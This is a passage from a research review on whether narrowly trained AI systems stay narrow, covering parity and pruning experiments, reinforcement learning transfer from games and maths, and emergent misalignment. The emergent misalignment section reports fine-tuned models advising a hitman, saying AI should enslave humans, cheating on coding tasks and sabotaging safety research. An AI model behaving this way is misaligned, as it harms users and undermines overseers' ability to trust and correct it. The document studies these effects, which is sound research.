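The studies discussed so far examine what broad or unusual data adds. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) instead asked whether developers can build a system that is very good at one thing and knows little else. They think such systems could be cheaper and safer than general ones, but observe that the best AI at any given task now tends to be good at nearly everything.

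Their main experiment uses a puzzle about parity, which is 1 if a set of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The input begins with a few control bits, each of which switches on a subtask, followed by a longer string of task bits. Each subtask has its own set of positions in that string, which the network is not told. If several subtasks are on, the network must give the parity of the bits at all their positions together.

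In a small version with two subtasks, subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, and subtask B uses positions 2 and 6. The task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Control bits | Subtasks on | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1, 1 | 0 (even) |
| 0 1 | B | 0, 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 1 1 | A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 (odd) |

A network that can already do A and B can easily solve the combined problem by taking the parity of their answers, 0 and 1, which is 1. A network trained only on combined problems has to discover all four positions at once. Partial progress gives it almost no guidance, because the parity of three of the right bits predicts the parity of all four no better than chance.

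The real experiment had four subtasks of four bits each, hidden in a string of 64 bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose the four positions for one subtask, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose all 16. These numbers roughly indicate how much harder the combined problem is to learn directly, although networks don't search through the choices one by one.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the combined one. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion samples, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion samples. Only a fifth of the samples in the mixture were of the combined task, so the networks that learned it had trained on fewer samples of it than the ones that failed.

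The networks in this comparison had two hidden layers (layers between input and output). The researchers suggest that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. In support of this explanation, networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly and succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, or 16 of 40 when the researchers widened the layer to match the two-layer networks' total number of weights.

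The objective of giving the right parity stayed the same throughout, and only the range of examples changed. The result supports the narrowness claim in one respect, since a system trained only on a narrow task may fail to learn a difficult skill even when every training example requires it. It also gives developers a reason to avoid narrow training. If the only practical way to build a strong specialist is to teach it many simpler skills, the specialist will have those skills too, and some of them may be useful for other things.

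The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They designed it to capture how complex skills build on simpler ones, and parity is exceptionally hard to learn without those simpler steps. They also point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

### Cutting a broad network down to one task

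If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer could train a general network and then remove what the product doesn't need. One method is pruning, which deletes neurons that contribute little to the chosen task. Michaud and colleagues first tried pruning on networks that had learned two separate families of parity tasks, aiming to keep the combined task from one family and remove the combined task from the other.

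The researchers measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on the wanted task, then removed the least important neurons first. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. In many networks, a similar amount of training on the unwanted task also restored some of the unwanted skill, even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill. The skills were entangled because they shared neurons, but the extent depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

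The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. In the example they describe in detail, they could then delete more neurons and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is encouraging, but a parity network is tiny and the researchers could list all its skills beforehand, whereas nobody has such a list for a large language model.

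They then compared ways of making small specialist models for two less artificial tasks, recognising handwritten even digits and predicting Python code. For Python, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta, and retrained what was left on code. To reach a given accuracy at a given size, this took less data than either training a small model from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. Pruning also gave the best results for digits.

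After retraining, however, the Llama model did about as well whether the researchers had deleted neurons at random or deleted the ones that seemed least important for Python. It apparently has no separate set of Python neurons that a developer could keep on their own. The researchers also did not test what the pruned models could still do outside the chosen task, so a developer who cuts a general model down to a coding assistant can't cite this study as evidence that other abilities are gone. To support the adaptation premise, the developer would have to try to restore those abilities with further training.

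Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a large model's generality comes from many separate, task-specific mechanisms or from one general algorithm. The answer also matters for the solution premise. If the mechanisms are separate, it should be possible in principle to extract the ones for a single task. But a strong narrow version may be hard to make if the model relies on one general algorithm, because the part that makes it good at the task would also make it general.

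### What in the data predicts transfer

Shared subject matter is a poor guide to transfer. Bracket sequences and paired-symbol recall differ in subject matter, but both require a network to look back for an earlier item. It is more useful to ask which operations the training data forces a network to perform and whether the dangerous task needs the same ones. In a related result, Lee and colleagues found that training on automata of intermediate complexity helped most with program code, which is fairly regular, while more complex automata helped most with web text.

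Data that a network can't easily memorise also seems to help, such as data in which every sequence follows a new rule. But more variety is not always better. In the same study, automata with only two cell states kept bringing gains as the amount of data grew, after the gains from automata with ten or 15 states had levelled off.

The form of a system's input data can matter as much as its content. In *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers*, Almeida, Winter and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to adjust the settings of other networks' training runs. They deliberately gave it ratios and rankings in place of each run's details, such as how training error compared with error on held-out data, so the inputs from a huge run looked much like those from a tiny one. The network was trained on runs averaging 170 seconds, yet its settings made a language model train about 2.5 times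 faster in runs that used up to 300 days of GPU time. Anyone judging a narrow system should therefore check whether its inputs would look similar in another setting.

Transfer also depends on how much data is available for the new task. Broad pretraining helps most when that data is scarce, as it probably is for many dangerous tasks. Few people, for example, publish complete records of successful cyberattacks. Broad pretraining can therefore weaken the protection a developer might expect from a lack of training examples.

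Narrow training from scratch works well when examples of the task are plentiful and the task can be learned in steps. Given enough Python data, small models trained from scratch overtook pretrained ones. Go has a perfect simulator that supplies unlimited games, and self-play lets a model learn in steps because its first opponent is also a beginner. Driving and crop-disease recognition have large collections of directly relevant examples.

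For such tasks, a developer can choose data that keeps the system's knowledge narrow without losing much performance. Starting from a general model is usually cheaper when the data has few examples or lacks the necessary steps.

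## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on one kind of task

When a developer builds a specialist from a general model, the model has already learned from broad data, so the premise that its training data is narrow doesn't hold. Researchers therefore study what the narrow training adds. It might improve only the trained task, weaken other abilities, or strengthen abilities that nobody was trying to train. Several teams have tested this by training a language model on one kind of task, such as games or maths problems, and measuring how its scores on other tasks changed. Unlike the game agents that started from random weights, these models could already read, write and solve many problems.

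### Learning from checked answers

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*. If p(q) is the probability that the model answers question q correctly in one attempt, training raises the average of p(q) over the training questions.

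In practice, the model attempts each question several times, and the training program scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes every token of the right attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps, so training can reinforce any way of reasoning that tends to end in the right answer. When the task is a game, the result of the game determines the reward instead of the checking program.

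If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore depends on occasional successes, although practice on easier questions may later enable the model to solve a hard one.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions that a person or a stronger model wrote.

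### Games compared with maths and programming

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared training on three subjects using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 4 billion weights. The researchers trained one copy on 100 games, including puzzles, arcade games and dungeon exploration, all drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained a second copy on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 programming problems. The first copy's average score on new instances of its games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

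The researchers then tested all three copies and the original model on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They used 3,100 problems of 31 kinds, including algebra, geometry and graphs.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% |
| 100 maths problems | 62.29% |
| 100 games | 63.48% |

All three kinds of training helped, so narrow training does not necessarily have narrow effects. The ranking of games above maths is less certain. The games copy led the maths copy by 1.19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. Because the team trained each copy only once, that interval reflects only the choice of test problems, and a second round of training might reverse the order. The games copy also led only when the models could write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, and the maths copy did better with limits of 2,000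 and 8,000 tokens. The games may have helped because they were more varied, since each game kept producing new situations while the maths problems were a fixed set.

Some of the improvement may have come from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit. The original model hit the limit on 22.55% of its answers, compared with 6.54% after training on games, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. But training on maths and programming also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this alone doesn't explain the differences between subjects. With the 8,000-token limit, accuracy also rose from 48.52% to 58.12% on the 23 kinds of puzzle in Reasoning Gym that are not games, so the gain didn't depend on the test's own games.

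The benefit did not clearly extend to harder tests. On recent maths contests, the copy trained on games scored 78.42%, compared with 78.55% for the original model. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% after the games training, while on a second set of software tasks it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call these results inconclusive and note that the Reasoning Gym puzzles may require some of the same skills as the games.

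### Models that play against themselves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain in an earlier experiment, *SPIRAL*, which trained models on three very simple games: tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides, and the only reward was the result of each game. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight maths and science benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on the poker game alone raised it to 43.4%.

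The researchers found habits in the models' written reasoning that appeared in both the games and the maths, such as splitting a problem into cases and calculating expected values. In poker, a player can list the cards an opponent might hold and consider how each would affect a bet. Listing cases is also a good way to start many maths problems, though the two tasks share little subject matter.

A model with 8 billion weights improved by about as much, from 39.5% to 49.6%. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points. Llama had already been trained to follow instructions, while both Qwen models were base models, which had only been pretrained. A base model may know how to solve a problem but fail to set out its work or give a final answer, so some of the Qwen models' ten-point gains may have come from learning to use abilities they already had.

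Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, were concerned that rewarding only wins would reinforce tricks that work in a single game. They kept the three games and Qwen3-4B-Base but also had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of games. The training signal became

advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. A win by calculating expected value therefore counts for more than a win by remembering that a king beats a queen.

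The model's score on AIME 2024, a hard maths contest, rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on the programming test HumanEval rose by about 10 points to 77.9%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. Training on the games also can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-4's ratings guided the smaller model on what good reasoning looks like.

Feng and colleagues also repeated the original SPIRAL training with its published code. On the AMC 2023 maths contest, their model scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. On another maths benchmark, however, the repeated training raised the score from 24.3% to 42.3%. The conclusion that self-play can improve maths performance is therefore safer than the result from any one contest.

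Similar transfer occurs in models that work with images. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 36,000 examples each of two games: Snake, on a 10 × 10 board, and a game of judging whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model's average score on three sets of maths questions with images rose by more than another model's had after training on maths. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths. As in the experiments with brackets and automata, transfer seems to depend on whether two tasks require the same operations.

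The Snake training did include some maths, however. Its prompts contained advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating distances on the grid to find the nearest apple, and this advice contributed to the transfer. The model's total score on seven unfamiliar Atari games also rose, from 1,253 to 2,251, but Ms. Pac-Man accounted for 700 points of the 998-point gain, and the model's score at Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

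### Maths training and imitation

Maths is a common subject for this kind of training because answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) studied whether training on maths improves performance in other domains. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*: reinforcement learning on maths improved performance in a wide range of other domains, while training models to imitate maths solutions helped much less. The GlyphBench results fit the first finding, since training on 100 maths problems added about six points on a test made up mostly of other kinds of puzzle.

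Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on games. They had a larger Qwen model play 25,000 games and trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate them. Its average on the eight benchmarks rose to 39.7%, about half the gain from self-play. Xie and colleagues suggest that imitation can reinforce memorisation of the training data, while playing for a reward may encourage more flexible strategies. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model produced itself, so the model has less need to copy another writer's incidental habits. The contrast applies to imitation of narrow data, since pretraining is also a form of imitation and it produced these general models.

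Reinforcement learning doesn't always encourage reasoning. Zeng and colleagues first trained models only on open-ended requests, such as writing and casual conversation, with another model scoring the replies. The trained models rarely began to reason step by step, but they learned to write longer answers, which scoring models tend to favour. The researchers then mixed about 36,000 of these requests with about 304,000 maths and science questions, so that reasoning learned on the checkable questions could carry over to the rest. They think the first attempt probably failed because scores from a model are easier to exploit than a check against a known answer, and because pretraining text contains worked reasoning mainly in science and maths. Developers therefore can't assume that tuning a model for conversation will have the same side effects as tuning it on checkable problems.

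### Training inside a computer

In games and maths problems, a model can usually only write text. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer on which they could run commands, edit files and use the internet. During training, the model answered questions about documents stored as files. It had to find the relevant passages and save its answer in another file. The documents covered many subjects and included fiction, news and academic tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained some copies in the sandbox on maths alone and others on software tasks alone.

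The table gives scores, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct when it used the sandbox during the test.

| Test | Before training | Document training | Maths training | Software training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32.5 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 21.2 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Fixing software | 11.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |

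The maths and software columns are the closest match to a narrowly trained specialist. Maths training raised scores on every test in the table, including software, while software training lowered physics and chemistry scores. The effects of narrow training therefore depend on the subject and can be negative.

Much of the gain came from learning to use the sandbox computer. Before document training, the model scored 46.0% on maths without the sandbox and lower with it. In the sandbox, it took an average of 23.7 steps per task and rarely did anything useful with the files or programs. After training, it took an average of 7.0 steps and used them more often. Its maths score without the sandbox also rose, but only to 51.0%.

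A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming could already use a computer. Access to the sandbox raised its maths score from 26.0% to 41.5% without further training. Document training then added only 1.2 points to that score. After this training, the model's score on long documents rose from 23.9% to 36.1%, but its score for following instructions in the sandbox fell by 2.3 points.

This kind of transfer should most concern someone relying on the narrowness claim. Running commands, searching files and installing programs are all useful in a cyberattack. A developer who trained a model to answer questions about documents might call it a reading assistant and never test how well it operates a computer. Cheng and colleagues did not test for hacking, so it is unknown how much the training would have helped.

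### A method that fails when the task changes

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, constructed a case in which, despite the gains seen elsewhere, the reasoning a model learned through rewards mostly did not carry over. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and the last digit with the difference between it and the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

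A model can derive the inputs in this way, or it can guess complete strings and check them one by one. After training on 18 functions, the model was about 90% accurate on six new functions of the same kind and usually derived its answers. The researchers then varied the task in several ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they asked for more answers, but fell to 6% under the largest variation, which used functions whose inputs and outputs had different lengths. The share of responses using derivation fell from 85% to 48%, and in most failures the model kept trying strings until it ran out of space.

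The model had learned a good method but often stopped using it on unfamiliar problems. The researchers could use the model's internal activity from before it had written any reasoning to predict, better than chance, which method it would use. This suggests that it sometimes chose a method out of habit, before analysing the function.

The researchers then trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with exactly one correct input. The test asked for several answers, so the new problems resembled it less than the original ones did, but accuracy on the largest change still rose to 25%, and the model derived its answers in 92% of cases. Accuracy averaged 21.7% across three training runs, compared with 5.3% without the added problems. It recovered only partly because the model still made mistakes in its derivations. The type of variety mattered more than the amount,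 since adding more functions of the original kind did not help.

The mixture also improved transfer to ordinary maths. The untrained model averaged 35.1% on six maths benchmarks. Training only on the original problems raised this to 35.9%, and training on the mixture raised it to 39.8%.

Pang and Wang chose this model because the task was at the edge of its abilities. A Llama model they tried reached only 27.1% on the original kind of problem after training, while a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after just 20 rounds. The collapse may therefore be less severe in stronger models. The result still partly supports the transfer premise, because a model can do very well on its training task and fail on a closely related one. But the model could do better than its 6% score with a different training mixture.

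### Whether training creates ability or brings it out

In the successful experiments, training may have given the models new abilities, or it may have made them use abilities they already had from pretraining. Yue and colleagues began this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models before and after training while allowing many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many problems or more. On this view, training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

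The number of attempts matters because a model that rarely solves a problem may still be likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. Training could raise its success rate on a single attempt from 2% to 60%, even though the model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

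Lin and colleagues measured how many maths problems two small models solved before and after standard training, though their aim was to test a new reward.

| Model and test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 64 attempts, before | 64 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 66.0% | 68.9% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 50.9% | 57.3% | 86.4% | 92.7% |
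| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 24.9% | 34.3% | 32.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 15.4% | 29.2% | 22.5% | 43.7% |

The first row fits the view of Yue and colleagues, since training improved the score with one attempt but not with 64 attempts. In the other three rows, the trained model also solved more problems with 64 attempts. That favours the view that training adds something, but not conclusively, because the untrained models might have caught up with thousands of attempts. Llama's attempts varied little before training. It scored 12.6% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 13.3% with 64, so a different prompt might have brought out solutions that repeated attempts did not.

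A third possibility is that training combines existing skills into new ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can learn through reinforcement learning to compose operations they already know. For example, a model that can reverse a string and add 1 to every digit might learn to do both in sequence. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but in practice it matters whether anyone could have got the model to do the task reliably before reinforcement learning.

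### Consequences for the adaptation premise

Both sides of the dispute weaken the argument that light adaptation would not give an already general model dangerous abilities, but for different reasons.

If training mainly brings out existing ability, a dangerous skill may be present in a model that almost always fails a test for it. An attacker might not even need to train the model. It is often easy to check whether a software exploit gives access, so someone could run the model hundreds of times and keep the one attempt that worked. In that case, a tester should allow many attempts and count a single success as evidence of the skill. A developer could also rely to some extent on tests of the original model, since narrow training would add little that a thorough search could not have found.

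If training creates new abilities, no number of attempts by the original model will show what it could do after training. Testers would have to train it on the dangerous task, or a similar one, and measure the result. Developers would also need to repeat the dangerous-capability tests after each round of narrow training, even when the training subject is harmless, because new skills might carry over to dangerous tasks.

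Training small models this way is cheap. Feng and colleagues used about 30 hours of processor time and spent roughly $100 on GPT-4's ratings, while Pang and Wang used eight processors for about a day. Anyone who can download a model's weights could afford a similar experiment, so it is reasonable to count this much training as light adaptation.

However, the studies offer little direct evidence about danger, because they tested the models on maths, science, puzzles and programming, and did not test whether training had made them better at hacking or manipulating people. Feng and colleagues included an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, in which their model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash more often than the SPIRAL model did. But they gave no result for the untrained model, so the comparison doesn't show whether playing games had made their model better at deceiving.

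Most of the trained models were also small (between 1.5 and 14 billion weights) and from the Qwen family, which makes it hard to predict what narrow training would add to a leading commercial model. A larger model might gain less because it already uses its abilities well, as the 30-billion-weight programming model did on most tests in the sandbox. It might also have more abilities for training to bring out.

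## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects, and whether researchers predicted them

Training on games or maths changed how well language models did at other tasks. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training data never mentions. The best-known example surprised the people who found it, so it is a useful test of how well researchers can predict the effects of narrow training.

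### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each task paired an ordinary request with code that had a security flaw, with no comment pointing out the flaw. In one example, a program that copied a file also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as expected.

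Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30, and discarded answers too incoherent to assess. The original model never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It advised a user fed up with their husband to consider a hitman, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

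Control experiments ruled out some simple causes. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The flawed code was not enough by itself either, because models trained on the same code showed no similar misalignment when the users in the data had asked for the flaws, for example for teaching. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not misbehave as broadly, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

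Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers caused the difference, since giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious. A referee for *Nature*, quoted in the *Peer Review File*, proposed an explanation that attributes less human reasoning to the model. A stated harmless purpose, on this view, may simply be a strong cue that preserves the model's usual behaviour.

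The effect can occur without code. The team instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, and it often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained new copies of GPT-4o on these lists, without the instruction. The new copies also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

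### How strong the effect is

In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues report results from their own work and from later studies.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful medical advice | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful legal advice | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful legal advice | 5% |

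Fine-tuning on insecure code had much less effect on weaker models. It produced almost no misalignment in GPT-4o-mini and a misalignment rate of roughly 5% in an open Qwen model built for programming. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, thinks a weaker model may not recognize why an undisclosed flaw is bad for the user.

Critics stress that the 20% figure comes from only eight questions, which the team selected. The team also used 48 preregistered questions to check that the result did not depend on those eight. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on the 48 questions was only about 6%, and a referee pointed out that the other models' rates were about 3% or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often on the same questions, and that they aimed to show that the effect exists, not to measure it exactly. This defence is fair, because the untuned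 model and the secure-code controls showed almost no misalignment, but the 20% figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which model judges the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* had three models score the same 400 answers from a narrowly tuned model, and they rated 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.50% of the answers as misaligned. Some answers counted as misaligned may also reflect the training subject carrying over into unrelated questions, rather than a general hostility to people. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* gives the example of a model trained on risky financial advice that offers more of it when asked "What is your wish?".

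*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found the effect very sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a more realistic case from Anthropic. Researchers there used something close to the company's standard training on programming tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers had it help with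 real safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

### Why training settles on a broad change

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give bad advice on one subject without changing its behaviour on others. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With a smaller share, it learned neither bad medical advice nor broad misalignment well.

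They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, here on non-medical questions. λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

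A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in three setups that let training change different amounts of the model. The broad solution had a lower error on the medical data itself and needed a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable. The narrow solution deteriorated faster when the researchers added random noise to what each model had learned, and the narrow model became broadly misaligned when they removed the penalty and continued training.

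Oddly, a model that misbehaves everywhere fits the medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow model has to detect that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

In an invented example, the broad model always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.9. The narrow model gives it 0.95 on 19 questions out of 20, but only 0.05 on the other, because it misses the medical context. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss, −ln(probability), is also higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.11 for the broad model. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and another commenter doubted that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question.

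In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by varying the learning rate, which is the size of each training step. They tested 29 schedules on one model and one subject. None produced a model that fitted the narrow data at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. This agrees with the finding that the broad solution is easier to reach, though a different model or method might still avoid it.

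Evans argues that bad medical advice and praise for dictators are linked inside a model because fine-tuning changes the personality of the assistant that the model simulates. Pretraining text contains many characters who are bad in general, but hardly any who are kind and honest except when writing Python, so a generally bad character is the more likely explanation of the fine-tuning data. As evidence, Betley and colleagues cite later work at OpenAI that found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions.

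Evans offered another hypothesis in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow training rewards malice on one subject while nothing rewards good behaviour on the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because Soligo and colleagues supplied good advice on other subjects and the model still became misaligned.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have broad effects. Soligo and colleagues also produced a narrowly misaligned model by repeating a handful of examples many times, although it gave bad medical advice much less often. When models are fine-tuned on new facts, researchers usually complain that they generalise too little. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models often generalise less flexibly from information they learn through fine-tuning than from the same information in a prompt. For example,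 a model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to work out that B is A. A developer therefore can't assume that the effects of fine-tuning will be as narrow as the data, or that they will be broader.

### A change of propensity

Emergent misalignment changes what a model tends to do, not what it can do. For example, GPT-4o could already write about hitmen before researchers trained it on insecure code. Betley and colleagues told a referee that their models showed no noticeable loss of knowledge or ability and used the abilities they already had to give harmful answers.

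The finding therefore bears on the narrowness claim only by analogy. It shows that a model fine-tuned only on code can still change outside programming, so the scope of a training set does not determine the scope of its effect. The same may be true of capabilities, but that needs its own evidence, such as the transfer from games to maths.

The analogy is much weaker for a system that started from random weights. Training on insecure code had broad effects because pretraining had already linked such code to other kinds of misconduct. Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a base model, so it does not require the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A Go network has learned nothing about people or malice, so it has no such link for narrow training to act on.

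### Whether researchers expected it

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to judge possible results of such experiments, without telling them what it had found. Evans says people did not expect the result. Betley and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. Evans calls it "a little survey" and doesn't say how many people responded or which results they considered more likely. If a quarter of all researchers would have predicted the result, for example, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The respondents were probably not a random sample either, since a research team tends to ask people it knows.

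The survey also can't show how often researchers are wrong about fine-tuning in general, because the team ran it in response to a result it found surprising. Researchers may predict most outcomes correctly, but those outcomes would be unlikely to lead to papers.

The survey's main advantage is that it came before publication, because people easily persuade themselves that a result was obvious once they have seen it. One *Nature* referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of people "very surprising". Another argued that it was easy to explain from earlier work, which had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal is a separate matter, since their models still usually refused such requests. The second referee gave this explanation after seeing the result, so even if it is correct, it is not evidence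 that anyone could have predicted the result.

### How people infer one ability from another

Judging capability requires a different kind of prediction, in which someone sees what a system can do at one task and infers what it could do at another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how members of the public make this inference. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic.

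For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. In a statistical model fitted to the responses, the average chance of people changing their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, seeing a model fail a basic question about colour made people more likely to change their estimate for a hard chemistry question, while seeing it succeed made little difference.

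This habit could lead someone to accept the narrowness claim too easily. A person who fails at an easy task will probably fail at a harder one, but language models can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Llama-2-70B, for instance, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. A model that makes a silly mistake may therefore still be able to do something difficult and dangerous.

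To find out how costly such misjudgments are, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the person's estimated probability that it would be right. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and an α of 99 suits someone who would use it only if at least 99% sure it is right.

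At the lower threshold, people's expectations matched GPT-4 better than any of the other seven models, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold, they matched GPT-4 worst, scoring 0.379, although the best score was only 0.392. The researchers conclude that a more capable model can give people false confidence, leading them to use it for questions it gets wrong.

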